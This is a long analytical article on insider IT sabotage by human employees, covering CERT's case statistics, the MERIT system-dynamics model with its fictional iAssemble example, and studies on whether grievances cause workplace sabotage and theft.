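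People outside the security staff noticed 71% of the incidents. Customers noticed 24%, supervisors 20% and other employees 51%, and several people often noticed the same incident. The other 29% includes incidents noticed by system administrators, whom Keeney and colleagues counted as security personnel. Many of the victims were small companies that may not have had a security team.

Customers sometimes suffered the damage directly. The technician who attacked five customers' systems over his pay first replaced his company's programs with versions that would not run, then planted a virus that would activate when a computer restarted. The next morning the customers found that the programs didn't work, restarted their computers, and lost the programs completely. Two of them had to stop retail operations for two days, and the technician's employer had to fly its IT staff to every site. In another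 case, a dismissed employee used an unchanged password to alter a company's voice mail system so that certain customers reached a pornographic telephone service.

These figures probably overstate how often sabotage is discovered through the damage it causes. If a colleague finds a logic bomb and removes it in time, the company has less reason to call the police, so the researchers were less likely to find such cases. They would have entirely missed sabotage that never caused a visible failure.

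### How investigators identified the insider

Investigators identified 75% of the insiders using manual procedures alone and 19% using both manual and automated procedures. They used system logs, the records a computer keeps of what happens on it, to identify 70%. They also used the insider's internet address (33%), phone records (28%), the username (24%) and auditing procedures (13%).

When investigators relied on logs, they used remote-access logs in 73% of cases, logs of file access and of changes to system files in 37% each, database or application logs in 30%, and email logs in 13%. Remote-access logs were so useful because they can show when someone connected from outside, through which account and from what address. An internet provider can then match the address to a subscriber. Many people still connected by dial-up modem, so phone company records could also identify the subscriber.

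In the consultant's case, investigators examined the organisation's server and logs and found connections through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into a network from outside. They traced these connections to his home computer using the internet provider's records, which he did not control. This took several weeks.

Attacks from inside the workplace leave no such trail. In 55% of the cases the insider used company equipment to get information for the attack, and in 56% of those the equipment was assigned to another employee, a department or a group. One contractor got into a network operations centre where the consoles were logged in as root, so a log of his actions there would have shown only that account. He deleted system files, a database and all the software on three servers, which cost the company over $200,000.

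For this reason, investigators often needed evidence from the computers. A forensic examination of the organisation's network, data or systems helped identify the insider in 41% of cases. In 24%, an examination of the insider's home equipment confirmed the identification, as with Timothy Lloyd's hard drive.

### Concealment and the falsified log

Most of the 49 insiders (76%) tried to avoid being caught. Fifteen tried to hide their identity, six tried to hide what they had done, and 16 tried to hide both. They deleted or changed records, faked their internet address, or worked through accounts and backdoors they had created. Counting the use of these accounts and backdoors as concealment inflates the figure somewhat, since an insider may create a backdoor account mainly to get in.

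All 49 insiders were eventually identified, because the study included only incidents with a known insider. Its figures therefore don't measure how often concealment works. The first investigation failed to identify the laid-off application developer who defaced his former employer's website, and investigators caught him only after he came back six weeks later and did more damage. If he had stopped after the first attack, his case might never have reached the researchers.

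Keeney and colleagues also cite a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives. Only 70% could say whether insiders or outsiders had committed an electronic crime or intrusion in the previous year, though some of the remaining 30% may have had none to report.

One insider tried to incriminate his supervisor. He diagnosed a network disruption and fixed it fairly quickly. Meanwhile, he put a logic bomb on the system and added a false entry to the network log to make it look as though his supervisor had downloaded the bomb. The logic bomb never went off, but he presented it and the log entry as evidence that his supervisor had caused the disruption. Keeney and colleagues do not say who really caused it or how anyone discovered the forgery.

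The accusation was plausible because the man who explained the crash had also fixed it, and because the log entry matched a real file that anyone could find on the system. An administrator who can edit a log can make it match anything else he has planted, so a second trace on the same system adds little evidence. Better corroboration comes from records he cannot change, such as a copy of the log on a computer that someone else runs, or a phone company's records.

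A forgery like this one could also have introduced an error into the study, because investigators used logs to identify 70% of the insiders and most of the insiders had been hired with privileged access. If such a forgery had succeeded, it would appear in the study as a solved case with the wrong person as the saboteur. Nothing suggests that this happened often, and evidence from outside the victim's own systems supported many of the identifications. Keeney and colleagues advise investigators to confirm that the owner of an account was the person using it.

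A later case of data theft by a senior developer named Sharp involved the same trick. In December 2020 he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of his employer's confidential data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he changed how long the company kept its logs and altered the names of session files to make coworkers seem responsible. He then worked on the team repairing the damage. He had hidden his internet address with a commercial VPN service, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed it, the department said when it announced his guilty plea.

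### What the organisations lost

Keeney and colleagues report that 81% of the organisations lost money. Their breakdown of losses by amount is consistent with a total of 45 organisations, eight of which do not appear in any band.

| Loss | Share of organisations | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to $20,000 | 42% | 19 |
| $20,001 to $50,000 | 9% | 4 |
| $50,001 to $100,000 | 11% | 5 |
| $100,001 to $200,000 | 2% | 1 |
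| $200,001 to $300,000 | 7% | 3 |
| $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 | 9% | 4 |
| More than $10,000,000 | 2% | 1 |

More than half of the organisations that lost money lost $20,000 or less, and the smallest reported loss was $500. Five organisations lost more than $1 million. Those five account for at least 86% of the total, assuming that each lost the minimum in its reported range and each of the other 32 lost the maximum. Keeney and colleagues open their report with the least typical case by cost, a defence manufacturer that lost more than $10 million.

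The size of that loss is also uncertain. Keeney and colleagues describe it as "in excess of $10 million", but elsewhere give the study's highest loss as "tens of millions of dollars". Only one organisation is in the top loss band, so both phrases presumably describe the same loss.

The manufacturer is probably Omega Engineering. If so, much of the loss was business that Omega believed it would otherwise have won. Omega's chief financial officer, Ralph Michel, testified about lost contracts and profits in the years after the attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Computerworld reported that he testified Omega had grown for 34 years before the crash, which he called "one of the principal reasons for the drop in sales, if not the reason". He may well have been right, but sales can fall for many reasons, so this loss is much harder to check than a repair bill. In its report on the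 sentencing, Computerworld put the cost of reprogramming at $2 million.

Money is also a poor measure of some of the harm. The attacks affected operations at about 75% of the organisations, for example through broken communications, blocked sales or lost data. The network manager who had told a coworker about his backdoors crashed a server and shut down his former company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days.

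Another insider was the lead developer of a critical application and had made sure that he held the only copy of its source code. After a demotion and a pay cut, he wiped the company laptop that held the copy. The company needed several months to recover the code from him and could not update the software in the meantime.

In 35% of the cases the insider also harmed a specific person. One insider attacked a company owner's reputation in emails, and another threatened company officers and posted social security numbers online. Keeney and colleagues found damage to the organisation's reputation in 28% of cases, less than one might expect given how often customers noticed the attacks.

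### Charges, sentences and deterrence

Prosecutors charged 44 of the 49 insiders (90%), a share that largely reflects where the researchers looked for cases. Of those 44, 27 faced federal charges, 16 faced state charges and one faced both. The most common charge was violating 18 USC 1030, the main federal computer crime law. Of those charged, 83% pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and another 5% pleaded no contest.

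Courts sentenced 71% of them to probation or supervised release, ordered 59% to pay restitution, and imprisoned 42%, or about 15 to 18 people. Prison terms ranged from two to 41 months and averaged 12, or about ten without the longest term. Probation averaged 36 months, and restitution ranged from $100 to $2 million. The application developer got five months in prison and two years of supervised probation, and had to pay his former employer $48,600.

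Keeney and colleagues also report that 85% of the insiders "did not consider the severity of the consequences." This appears in a section on what happened to the insiders, so it probably refers to consequences for them. If the figure is right, the threat of a long prison sentence would have had little effect on most of them.

The researchers interviewed only one of the 49 insiders. What a defendant tells the police or a judge is weak evidence, because it sounds better to say he didn't think about the consequences than to admit he did and went ahead anyway. The researchers may also have counted some insiders as not having considered the consequences just because the files didn't mention it. Keeney and colleagues do not explain how they decided.

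The figure is also somewhat at odds with the evidence of planning and concealment. If 85% had not considered the severity of the consequences and 76% tried to hide, at least 61% tried to hide without having considered how severe the consequences could be. People who hide their identity usually know they could get into trouble. They may have expected an angry phone call from a former boss rather than a federal charge, or they may have thought nobody would catch them. Harsher sentences would do little to deter people who thought they wouldn't be caught, but a higher chance of being caught might.

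Few of the 49 insiders had much reason to expect prison. CIOL's *Computer programmer sentenced in NJ sabotage case* reported that prosecutors said Lloyd's case was the first of its kind to go to trial under a new federal law. The jury convicted him in May 2000, and at least 29 of the 49 attacks took place before 2000. Lloyd's judge spoke of the need to deter others. In 2025, a court sentenced another insider to four years for planting "kill switch" code on his employer's network, and an FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice hoped the sentence would send "a strong message".

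Other recent prison sentences are within the study's range. A fired cloud engineer got 24 months (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*, 2023), and an infrastructure engineer who reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin got 32 months (Townsend, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, 2026).

The study cannot show whether such sentences deter anyone, because it includes only people who went ahead with sabotage. An administrator who considered it, remembered Lloyd and dropped the idea would not appear in a court database. The 85% may therefore describe the minority whom the prospect of punishment did not stop, and be a poor guide to everyone else with the same access.

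## How does the MERIT model explain the path from disappointment to attack?

The 2005 sabotage report gives separate percentages for what the insiders resented, how they got in and what they damaged. CERT's researchers built the MERIT models to show how these factors acted on one another in the months before an attack. In the best-known version, published by Moore and colleagues in 2008, an employee comes to expect a degree of freedom or recognition and then loses it. He behaves badly, and his managers punish him, which makes him angrier. Meanwhile he collects secret ways into the system, and managers who trust him do not look for them.

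### Influences, stocks and loops

MERIT uses system dynamics, which models a problem as quantities that change over time and affect one another. This method suits problems in which the obvious remedy makes things worse. Moore and colleagues give the example of levees, which keep a river off its natural flood plain and so lead to more severe floods.

The model's basic element is an influence, drawn as an arrow from one quantity to another. An influence is positive if the two quantities move in the same direction (more monitoring leads to more discoveries) and negative if they move in opposite directions (a manager who trusts an employee more will monitor him less). Each arrow shows the effect when all else stays equal, so other influences may outweigh it.

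Some quantities are stocks, which build up or run down over time like the water in a bath. Flows are the rates at which stocks rise and fall. The number of accounts an insider can use is a stock, and the number he creates each month is a flow. Stocks preserve the effects of past actions, so a backdoor account created in March still works in July unless someone removes it.

A feedback loop is a chain of influences that returns to its starting point. Reinforcing loops amplify change, as in a flu epidemic, where more infected people infect still more. Balancing loops resist change, as a thermostat does. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of negative influences and reinforcing otherwise, because each negative influence reverses the direction of a change and two reversals cancel out. With a thermostat, a warmer room means less heating (negative), and less heating means a cooler room (positive).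 There is one reversal, so the initial warming leads to cooling.

The 2008 model has six loops, two of which differ only in the type of monitoring.

| Loop | Chain of influences | Negative influences | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Higher expectations → more freedom taken and allowed → still higher expectations | 0 | Reinforcing |
| B1 | Bad conduct → discovery → sanctions → less bad conduct | 1 | Balancing |
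| R2 | Disgruntlement → bad conduct → discovery → sanctions → more disgruntlement | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R3 | Technical preparation → hidden access → better concealment → more preparation | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R4a and R4b | Trust → less monitoring → fewer discoveries → lower perceived risk → more trust | 2 | Reinforcing |

### From expectation to punishment

Loop R1 operates while everyone is still content. An employee takes a liberty, and a lax manager lets it pass. The liberty becomes normal, and the employee expects a little more. Moore and colleagues assume that personal predispositions make expectations rise faster in some people than in others.

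A precipitating event then removes or restricts something the employee has got used to. It may be a dismissal, a lost promotion or a new supervisor who enforces the rules. In the model, disgruntlement depends on the gap between what the employee expects and what he gets.

Disgruntlement often shows first in behavioural precursors, meaning personal conduct that precedes an attack and is associated with it. Examples are quarrels with coworkers and a sudden run of late arrivals. Managers who notice may impose sanctions, such as a formal reprimand, a demotion or the loss of remote access. The sanctions may curb the conduct, as managers intend (B1), or deepen the disgruntlement and lead to worse conduct (R2).

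*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a case that fits R2. A 20-year-old webmaster and systems administrator at a government facility often came in late, disappeared for long periods and made racial and sexual remarks. His supervisor took a month to address any of this. The webmaster became hostile at their meeting, and the project manager warned him that further trouble would cost him his job. He then came in late seven more times and had more quarrels, so management confined him to a single isolated server and reduced his remote access. After another dispute, the supervisor drafted a letter of dismissal but did not give it to him. The webmaster broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter, and planted a logic bomb that could go off in two ways.

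The webmaster's behavior got worse after each sanction, but this does not show that the sanctions caused it. He had lost an earlier job for misconduct and might have got worse however his managers responded. The project manager thought the webmaster had planted the bomb to frighten the staff into keeping him. If so, he was bargaining for his job, a motive missing from all six loops.

Moore and colleagues write that the insider's predispositions largely determine whether sanctions calm or inflame him. This makes the account hard to refute, because B1 covers the people whom sanctions calm, R2 covers the rest, and researchers identified the predispositions that are supposed to separate them only after the attack. Band and colleagues add that an insider who has already decided to attack may respond to sanctions by hiding his activities better. His managers would then see his conduct improve,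 just as if the sanctions had worked.

### Hidden access and misplaced trust

Disgruntlement can also lead to technical precursors, meaning computer activity that comes before an attack and is associated with it. This includes preparing the damage, such as by writing a logic bomb or sabotaging backups, and creating access paths the organization doesn't know about, such as backdoor accounts.

In loop R3, hidden access paths make it easier for an insider to conceal his actions, which may embolden a cautious insider to prepare further and acquire more paths. Better concealment also means that the organisation discovers fewer hidden paths, so more of them stay in place. This second chain has two negative influences, so it is also reinforcing.

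R3 depends on the insider's wish not to be caught. Moore and colleagues note that an insider who acts on impulse, or does not care about the consequences, may use any access he has, whether or not the organization knows about it. A very risk-averse insider may attack only through paths he believes are secret, and he may be wrong about which paths are secret.

Loops R4a and R4b form what CERT calls the "trust trap". The risk of an attack depends on what the insider does, but managers can judge it only by what they discover. If they trust him, they monitor him less and discover less, so the risk seems low and their trust seems justified. One loop involves monitoring his personal conduct and the other his computer activity.

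Band and colleagues describe two cases that show how this can happen. In one, the lead developer held the only copy of his company's source code and later wiped it. For several years his managers did not ask for backup copies because they thought the request would show distrust. When new managers demanded them, he refused. The other case is the logic bomb at a manufacturer, probably Omega Engineering. The insider's supervisor had tried to dismiss him earlier, but the owners, who had known him for years, overruled the supervisor. Management also declined to monitor his computer use.

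The same loop can run in the opposite direction. After one discovery, managers perceive more risk, so they trust less, monitor more and discover more. Moore and colleagues recommend using this effect to decide whom to watch closely, but warn that excessive monitoring lowers morale. Band and colleagues add that it can increase disgruntlement, which would feed R2.

### Ian and iAssemble

CERT's real case files were too sensitive to use in training, so the researchers invented a company called iAssemble that builds computers to order. Its founders, Chris and Caroline, hire a technician named Ian at the start. He has no degree but works hard. He writes most of the software that runs the assembly machinery and spends four years as the only system administrator. Nobody limits what he does, and he comes to regard the network as his own (R1).

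As the company grows, the founders hire Lance as lead administrator over Ian, and James as a junior for Ian to train. This is the precipitating event. Ian complains to James that he gets "piddling projects" while others ruin what he built. He stalls work so that Lance misses deadlines, and Caroline gives Ian a written warning. Enraged, he has a row with a colleague, who resigns the next day (R2). Caroline then puts Ian on probation and threatens to dismiss him if there is more trouble.

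The final warning seems to work for a while, as in B1, but Ian spends these months writing and testing a logic bomb and creating a backdoor account on the server that runs the machinery (R3). Sales rise by 68% in a quarter, and employees give one another access whenever it speeds up the work. James shares his password with Ian. In the push to release new software, the company lets its security practices slip (R4a and R4b).

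Ian still bullies people, and in July 2001 the founders decide to dismiss him. They plan for Lance to disable Ian's access and change the passwords of all shared accounts while Caroline tells him, and a guard then escorts him out. Lance has doubts about the company's recent security practices but keeps them to himself. That night Ian logs in from home with James's password, uses his backdoor account to reach the server, and plants the logic bomb. A week later it deletes the company's critical software. Investigators trace the attack through the logs to James, who had forgotten sharing his password. They then find that someone had connected to his account from Ian's home.

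Ian needed both the shared password and the backdoor account, so iAssemble could have stopped this attack by changing the password or closing the account. Moore and colleagues suggest that the company should have made every employee change passwords when Ian left. This would have stopped him at James's account, even if nobody knew about the backdoor.

The 2006 version of the story, by Cappelli and colleagues, casts more doubt on the idea that vigilance solves the problem. Before dismissing Ian, the company cuts his pay, grows worried and starts auditing access. The audits find many forgotten accounts, including some of Ian's, but miss the backdoor account and the shared password. This version is also less polished, with the bomb going off after three months in the main text but after two in the appendix.

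The 2008 version of iAssemble closely resembles the Omega case. In both, a sole administrator puts critical programs on one server, ends up with the only backups, tests his logic bomb in advance, and loses his job on 10 July. Moore and colleagues say that any resemblance to a real case is unintentional. Either way, iAssemble is useful for teaching but isn't evidence for the model, because the same researchers wrote it to illustrate their findings.

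In September 2006 CERT and Carnegie Mellon's Entertainment Technology Center began turning the model into a training game, MERIT-Interactive. Players decide how a simulated business should handle insiders and see the results. By 2008 the team had a prototype and was seeking money for a finished version.

### Counting the access paths

The most practical part of the model divides an insider's access paths into two stocks, those the organisation knows about and those it does not. Four flows change these stocks. The organisation can forget a known path, discover an unknown one or disable a known one, and the insider can secretly acquire new paths.

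An organisation can lose track of an access path without any wrongdoing. Moore and colleagues describe a manager who gives a software developer the administrator password during a busy period. Nobody keeps a list of who has it, and the manager later leaves. The developer now has an access path that the organisation does not know about.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly unknown access paths can accumulate. Suppose an employer knows of ten access paths that an administrator has. Each month it forgets 5% of them and grants new ones at the same rate, so the known number stays at ten. Half a path becomes unknown each month, and after a year without audits there are six unknown paths. If the employer granted no new paths, there would be 4.6, because the number of known paths left to forget would shrink.

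Now suppose monthly audits find a quarter of the unknown paths, and the employer closes them. The number of unknown paths then grows toward two, because at two the audits remove half a path a month, which is as fast as the employer forgets them. After a year the number is 1.9.

On the day of dismissal, the employer can disable all ten access paths it knows about and believe it has shut the administrator out. He still has six others if the employer has not done regular audits, and about two if it has. One is enough for an attack if it works from outside the building, so regular audits reduce the danger but do not remove it.

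Audits also take time to work. If the employer in this example starts them only when trouble begins, with six paths already unknown, 3.7 are still unknown after three months and 2.7 after six. This is roughly what happens to iAssemble in the 2006 version. Keeping better records does more than auditing here. If the employer forgets only 1% of the paths each month, there are 1.2 unknown paths after a year without audits and 0.4 with them.

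The example understates the employer's difficulty because it treats every unknown path as equally easy to find. A backdoor account that an insider has disguised is harder to find than an old login nobody remembers. The example also leaves out paths the insider acquires on purpose. If he added one every two months, the totals of unknown paths in the case with ten paths and 5% forgetting would all double.

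### Seven observations and their figures

Moore and colleagues reported how often seven features occurred in the cases they modelled.

| Feature | Share of the modelled cases | Matching number of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions contributed to the risk | 100% | 18 of 18 with data |
| The insider had unmet expectations | 100% | All 30, as stated |
| One or more stressful events came before the attack | 97% | 29 of 30 |
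| Supervisors or coworkers noticed concerning behaviour | 97% | 29 of 30 |
| The organisation missed technical precursors | 87% | 26 of 30 |
| The insider created access paths unknown to the organisation | 75% | No whole number out of 30 |
| The insider exploited weak access controls | 93% | 28 of 30 |

Three-quarters of 30 is 22.5, so the 75% must be a share of fewer than 30 cases, perhaps 21 of 28 or 18 of 24. Moore and colleagues do not say how many cases lacked the information.

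The technical report gives the number of cases as 30, but the abstract of the book chapter version by Moore and colleagues gives 54. The documents support 30 as the number behind these figures. Band and colleagues explain that the team reached it by starting with the 49 sabotage cases and keeping those with enough information about how events unfolded. The 97% figure also fits 30 rather than 54, because 29 out of 30 rounds to 97% and no whole number out of 54 does. Since 54 is more than 49, it must include sabotage cases from outside the 2005 report, perhaps from CERT's larger collection, but neither version explains the higher number.

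The origin of the 30 cases is slightly unclear. Moore and colleagues describe them all as cases from the Insider Threat Study. Band and colleagues write that the team also searched the files of the Defense Personnel Security Research Center and chose the 30 based on the information available "from both sources", so a few may have come from the Center's files.

The two reports also give different figures for how many insiders had behaved in a concerning way. Band and colleagues found such behaviour in all but three of the sabotage cases, or 90%. Moore and colleagues give 97%, which cannot be right if the cases are the same. They may have taken that figure by mistake from the 2005 report, where 80% of the insiders showed concerning behaviour and other people at work noticed it in 97% of those cases.

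The case of the database expert who deleted her former employer's data shows how much the first observation depends on how a case is told. In Keeney and colleagues' version, her reviews declined after she complained about her coworkers, which suggests that the workplace did much of the harm. In Band and colleagues' version, doctors diagnosed a depressive disorder, then her performance declined, and the conflicts with coworkers began after that. They conclude that her illness "was clearly a personal predisposition" that led to a need for revenge.

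Moore and colleagues say they validated the seven observations against data from the Insider Threat Study. They had derived the observations from the same cases, so this check could show only that they had summarised those cases fairly. The arrows in the model represent one feature leading to the next, but the percentages measure only how often each feature occurred.

### The comparison with espionage

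Band and colleagues built a similar model of espionage from nine cases that involved computers, and the two models had so much in common that they combined them into a third. In both crimes they saw personal predispositions, stressful events, visible misconduct and managers who missed the signs. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, repeatedly searched the bureau's case system for his own name. The system logged every search, but nobody reviewed the logs until he came under suspicion. But spies mostly used access they legitimately had, often over years and for money, whereas most saboteurs struck once, often after dismissal and through hidden access. Stress affected all but one of the saboteurs, compared with six of the nine spies. Band and colleagues concluded that the two crimes were "variations on the same aberrant behavior". That conclusion is too strong to draw from nine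 spies whom the defence centre had selected. The researchers had also largely built the sabotage model before they started on espionage. They wrote that they sometimes had to describe things more abstractly than in either model to find the common ground, and at that level many kinds of misconduct at work would look alike.

### The simulation

The 2008 report contains diagrams but no simulation results. Cappelli and colleagues published results in 2006 from an earlier version of the model, which simulated 104 weeks. They measured an insider's freedom on the company's systems in "freedom units", and disgruntlement, precursors and damage in "severity units". They also counted sanctions and access paths, and expressed the quality of the company's audits as a percentage.

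The insider starts with 10 freedom units, the amount that company policy allows. In one run, under a lax supervisor, his actual and expected freedom rise together until about week 40, when he has more than twice what the policy allows and the supervisor will go no further. In another run, a strict supervisor arrives in week 20 and cuts his freedom back to 10. By then his expectations have risen by about 40%, and they take about 72 weeks to return to their original level, around week 92. Cappelli and colleagues regard this slow decline as the period of greatest danger.

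They also varied how readily the company offered counselling or other help. With little help, the insider's disgruntlement rises to almost three times its normal level by about week 24, and he receives two sanctions. With more help he is much less disgruntled and receives only one.

In the model's attack runs, bad conduct begins in week 20, and technical precursors follow about four weeks later. With audit quality at 50%, the company dismisses the insider at about week 32 and closes every access path it knows about, but he attacks through paths it missed at about week 38. With audit quality at 80%, he begins to prepare but never has enough hidden access to attack. The outcome changes from attack to no attack at an audit quality between 68% and 69%.

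Employers cannot use that figure as a target, because Cappelli and colleagues had not yet worked out what it means for an audit to be of a certain quality. The threshold also depends on their assumption that the insider will not strike until he can do 2 severity units of damage.

They do give an equation for the quality of the company's access control:

access control quality = w × (score for unknown paths) + (1 − w) × (score for known paths)

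Each score is perfect when there are no surplus paths and falls as their number rises towards a set maximum. Known paths are surplus if the insider does not need them for his job. The weight w is above one half because unknown paths matter more. Cappelli and colleagues give no value for w and show the fall in the scores only as a graph. As an illustration, suppose w is 0.7, the maximum is 10 paths and the scores fall in a straight line. An employer with six unknown paths and two surplus known ones then has a quality of 0.52. If audits cut the unknown paths to two, the quality rises to 0.8.

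Cappelli and colleagues did not fit the simulation to data, and they describe calibration and validation as future work. Their main check was to compare the simulated curves with the rise and fall of access control in the iAssemble story, but this is a weak test because they also wrote the story. They say that the simulations mimic the patterns in most of the real cases, but they don't show a comparison with any particular case.

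Real cases would not have been a demanding test of the model's timing, because almost any simulated delay would fall within the range they cover. In the simulation, the attack comes about 18 weeks after the first bad conduct. Band and colleagues cite nine cases studied by the psychologist Eric Shaw, in which signs of disgruntlement appeared between one and 48 months before the attack.

The simulation assumes that an attack greatly reduces the insider's disgruntlement, which conflicts with a case in the 2005 report. The laid-off application developer who defaced his former employer's website came back six weeks later and did more damage. Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that they were still investigating how an attack affects disgruntlement.

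### What kind of prediction this is

Moore and colleagues place their work in the middle of a scale, borrowed from the system dynamics researcher Dennis Meadows, that runs from exact predictions to philosophical speculation. The middle category is "conditional imprecise projections". In their example, a model of this kind may suggest that a bank will lose less to insider fraud if it checks the background of every new employee, but it cannot predict how much less, or which employee will cause the losses.

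On that reading, the simulation's useful result is that better audits can prevent an attack even after the insider has begun to prepare, and the 68% figure is incidental. Even the general result follows from the assumptions of Cappelli and colleagues that audits find hidden paths and that an insider who wants to conceal himself needs such paths to attack.

Band and colleagues are less consistent. They call their models descriptive and say that predictive ones would need more data on how countermeasures affect the risk, but in their conclusion they write that the approach "can now be used to test" proposed policies before anyone adopts them. Without those data, such a test would only reflect what the researchers already believed about the policy.

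## Does grievance cause sabotage, or only accompany it?

MERIT models disappointment as a cause of attacks, but CERT's researchers based this on cases that all ended in an attack. The files include nobody who, for example, missed a promotion, resented it for a month and went back to work. Without such people for comparison, the cases can't show whether grievances cause sabotage or are just common among employees.

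### The employees who did nothing

In their 2005 report, Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the saboteurs had held a grievance beforehand, but they did not measure how many similar staff held one too. The finding therefore can't show whether aggrieved employees were more likely to attack. If 85% of the technical staff at those organisations had a grievance, aggrieved employees were no more likely to attack than contented ones. They were nearly six times as likely if the share was 50%, and about 23 times as likely if it was 20%.

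Even the largest of these ratios would leave it uncertain whether grievance causes sabotage. An employee who bullies colleagues and ignores rules is likely to be reprimanded and to resent it. The same disposition might also lead him to wipe a server, in which case gentler management might not have prevented the attack.

CERT's broad definitions make it harder to tell whether grievance causes sabotage. Moore and colleagues reported an unmet expectation in all 30 MERIT cases. But CERT counted so many kinds that plausibly 95% of ordinary employees have at least one. If so, 30 employees picked at random would all have one about a fifth of the time.

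Personal predispositions are just as broad a category. The same authors list arrests and spouse abuse as examples, but also panic attacks, personality conflicts and misuse of working time. A search for all of these in several years of an ordinary employee's records would often find at least one. The authors define stressful events as those that cause concerning behaviour in people predisposed to malicious acts. This builds the conclusion into the term, because a reprimand that an employee took calmly would not count as a stressful event.

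The researchers who answered the questions about each case knew how it had ended, as did the managers and coworkers they interviewed. Once someone has deleted the customer database, an argument they lost over a deadline seems much more important than it did at the time. Band and colleagues acknowledge that the modelling group sometimes had to infer why insiders had behaved as they did, because it lacked the data. Since the group was building a model in which stress leads to misconduct, it was likely to infer stress.

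A familiar story may have influenced them too. *Two Images Of Workplace Sabotage* (Seabright, Ambrose and Schminke, 2011) describes a picture of sabotage in which an employer mistreats someone, who becomes outraged and takes revenge in a single extreme, conspicuous act. Such acts are also the most likely to reach a newspaper or a court, where the researchers looked for cases.

The team chose only well-documented cases for its set of 30, which probably strengthened the pattern of grievance before sabotage. Files tend to be more detailed when there were quarrels and warnings to record, so the team was more likely to leave out an insider who kept his resentment to himself or had none.

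CERT's answer to some of this is Moore and colleagues' caution that comparing cases cannot support confident claims about all sabotage. That is a fair defence of their report as a description of 30 attacks, but not of their claim that predispositions set the attackers apart from their coworkers, because they had not studied any coworkers. Band and colleagues recognised the gap and recommended collecting data on how common the risk factors are in proportion to actual insider attacks.

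Case files can still be good evidence about the cause of a single attack. The graphic artist defaced his company's website within hours of hearing about his suspension, and he gave the suspension as his reason. It is hard to believe that he would have done it that day anyway. But his case doesn't show how many suspended employees never retaliate.

### A pay cut at two factories

A better test would compare a group in which everyone suffered a loss, whatever their character, with a group in which no one did. Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) came close to this.

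After losing two large contracts, an American manufacturer of small mechanical parts avoided layoffs by cutting everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. It did not cut pay at a third plant, which the lost contracts did not affect. Greenberg, a management researcher at Ohio State University, helped the company explain the cut in two different ways. At Plant A, the president met the staff for about 90 minutes. He showed them charts of the company's cash flow, apologized, told them he would take the same cut, and answered questions for about an hour. At Plant B, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts, and offered to take one or two questions before he caught a plane.

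Every week for 30 weeks, headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg was testing measured the share of tools, supplies and other stock that they could not account for. Greenberg used this share as his measure of theft. He also asked employees how fair they thought their pay was, on a scale from 20 to 90.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 15% cut | 15% cut | No cut |
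| Explanation | Full and apologetic | Brief | None needed |
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Fairness score before the cut | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fairness score during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. During the cut, Plant B lost 5.2 percentage points more of its stock than Plant C, and Plant A lost 2.0 points more than Plant C. If the plants were otherwise alike, Plant A's fuller explanation prevented about 60% of the extra theft.

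This supports MERIT's idea that people react to a loss partly according to what they thought they were owed. It also suggests that, besides the size of a loss, the way an employer explains it matters, which MERIT's diagrams leave out. Greenberg later found something similar in an experiment with students. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who got only a curt explanation of their pay took too much money more often than students who got a thorough one.

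In the factory study, theft also rose at Plant A, although the staff there thought their pay was about as fair as before. Some of them may have stolen because they were short of money, not because they felt cheated. Greenberg could not check, because he knew the theft rate for each plant but not who had stolen. He also could not tell whether the thieves wanted the goods or just wanted the company to lose them, which would be closer to sabotage.

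The study also covered only three plants. Greenberg chose at random which of the two plants with pay cuts would get which explanation, but with one plant for each, randomization could not even out differences between them, such as a stronger local habit of pilfering. The explanations differed in several ways, including the facts given, the apology and the rank of the speaker, so he could not tell which of these mattered. His fairness scores come only from people who stayed and completed the questionnaires, so they omit the 12 who resigned from Plant B during the pay cut. Those 12 may have been the angriest people there, and as far as anyone knows, their only response was to leave.

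### Tyres made during a labour dispute

In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres whose treads could come off. US regulators linked the Firestone tyres under investigation to 271 deaths. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) examined whether a bitter dispute at Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had contributed to the failures.

In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and 30% lower pay for new employees. Its workers went on strike that July, and it hired replacements. In May 1995 the union offered to send its members back to work without conditions, but the company kept the replacements and took strikers back only as it needed them. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

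Krueger and Mas compared the tyres that Decatur made in these years with its tyres from before and after the dispute, and with similar tyres from plants in North Carolina and Quebec. Four years after production, tyres made during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim for damage or injury as tyres from the other plants. After adjusting for the tyres' age, the number produced and other differences, they estimated that the dispute had multiplied Decatur's claims by about 4.4. They also estimated that the extra defects had caused more than 40 deaths.

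Firestone blamed the design of the Ford Explorer and the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended. But tyres made at Decatur during the dispute also did worse than the others in Firestone's own stress tests, which ran tyres at fixed pressure and rising speed until they burst.

The timing of the defects suggests that inexperienced replacements were not the whole problem. Tyres made early in the strike, when replacements were making many of them, drew relatively few complaints. Complaints were high for tyres made in the first half of 1994, when the company was demanding concessions from its experienced workers. They peaked again for tyres made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had replaced them. Tiredness from 12-hour shifts cannot explain the first peak, because the company introduced those shifts during the strike.

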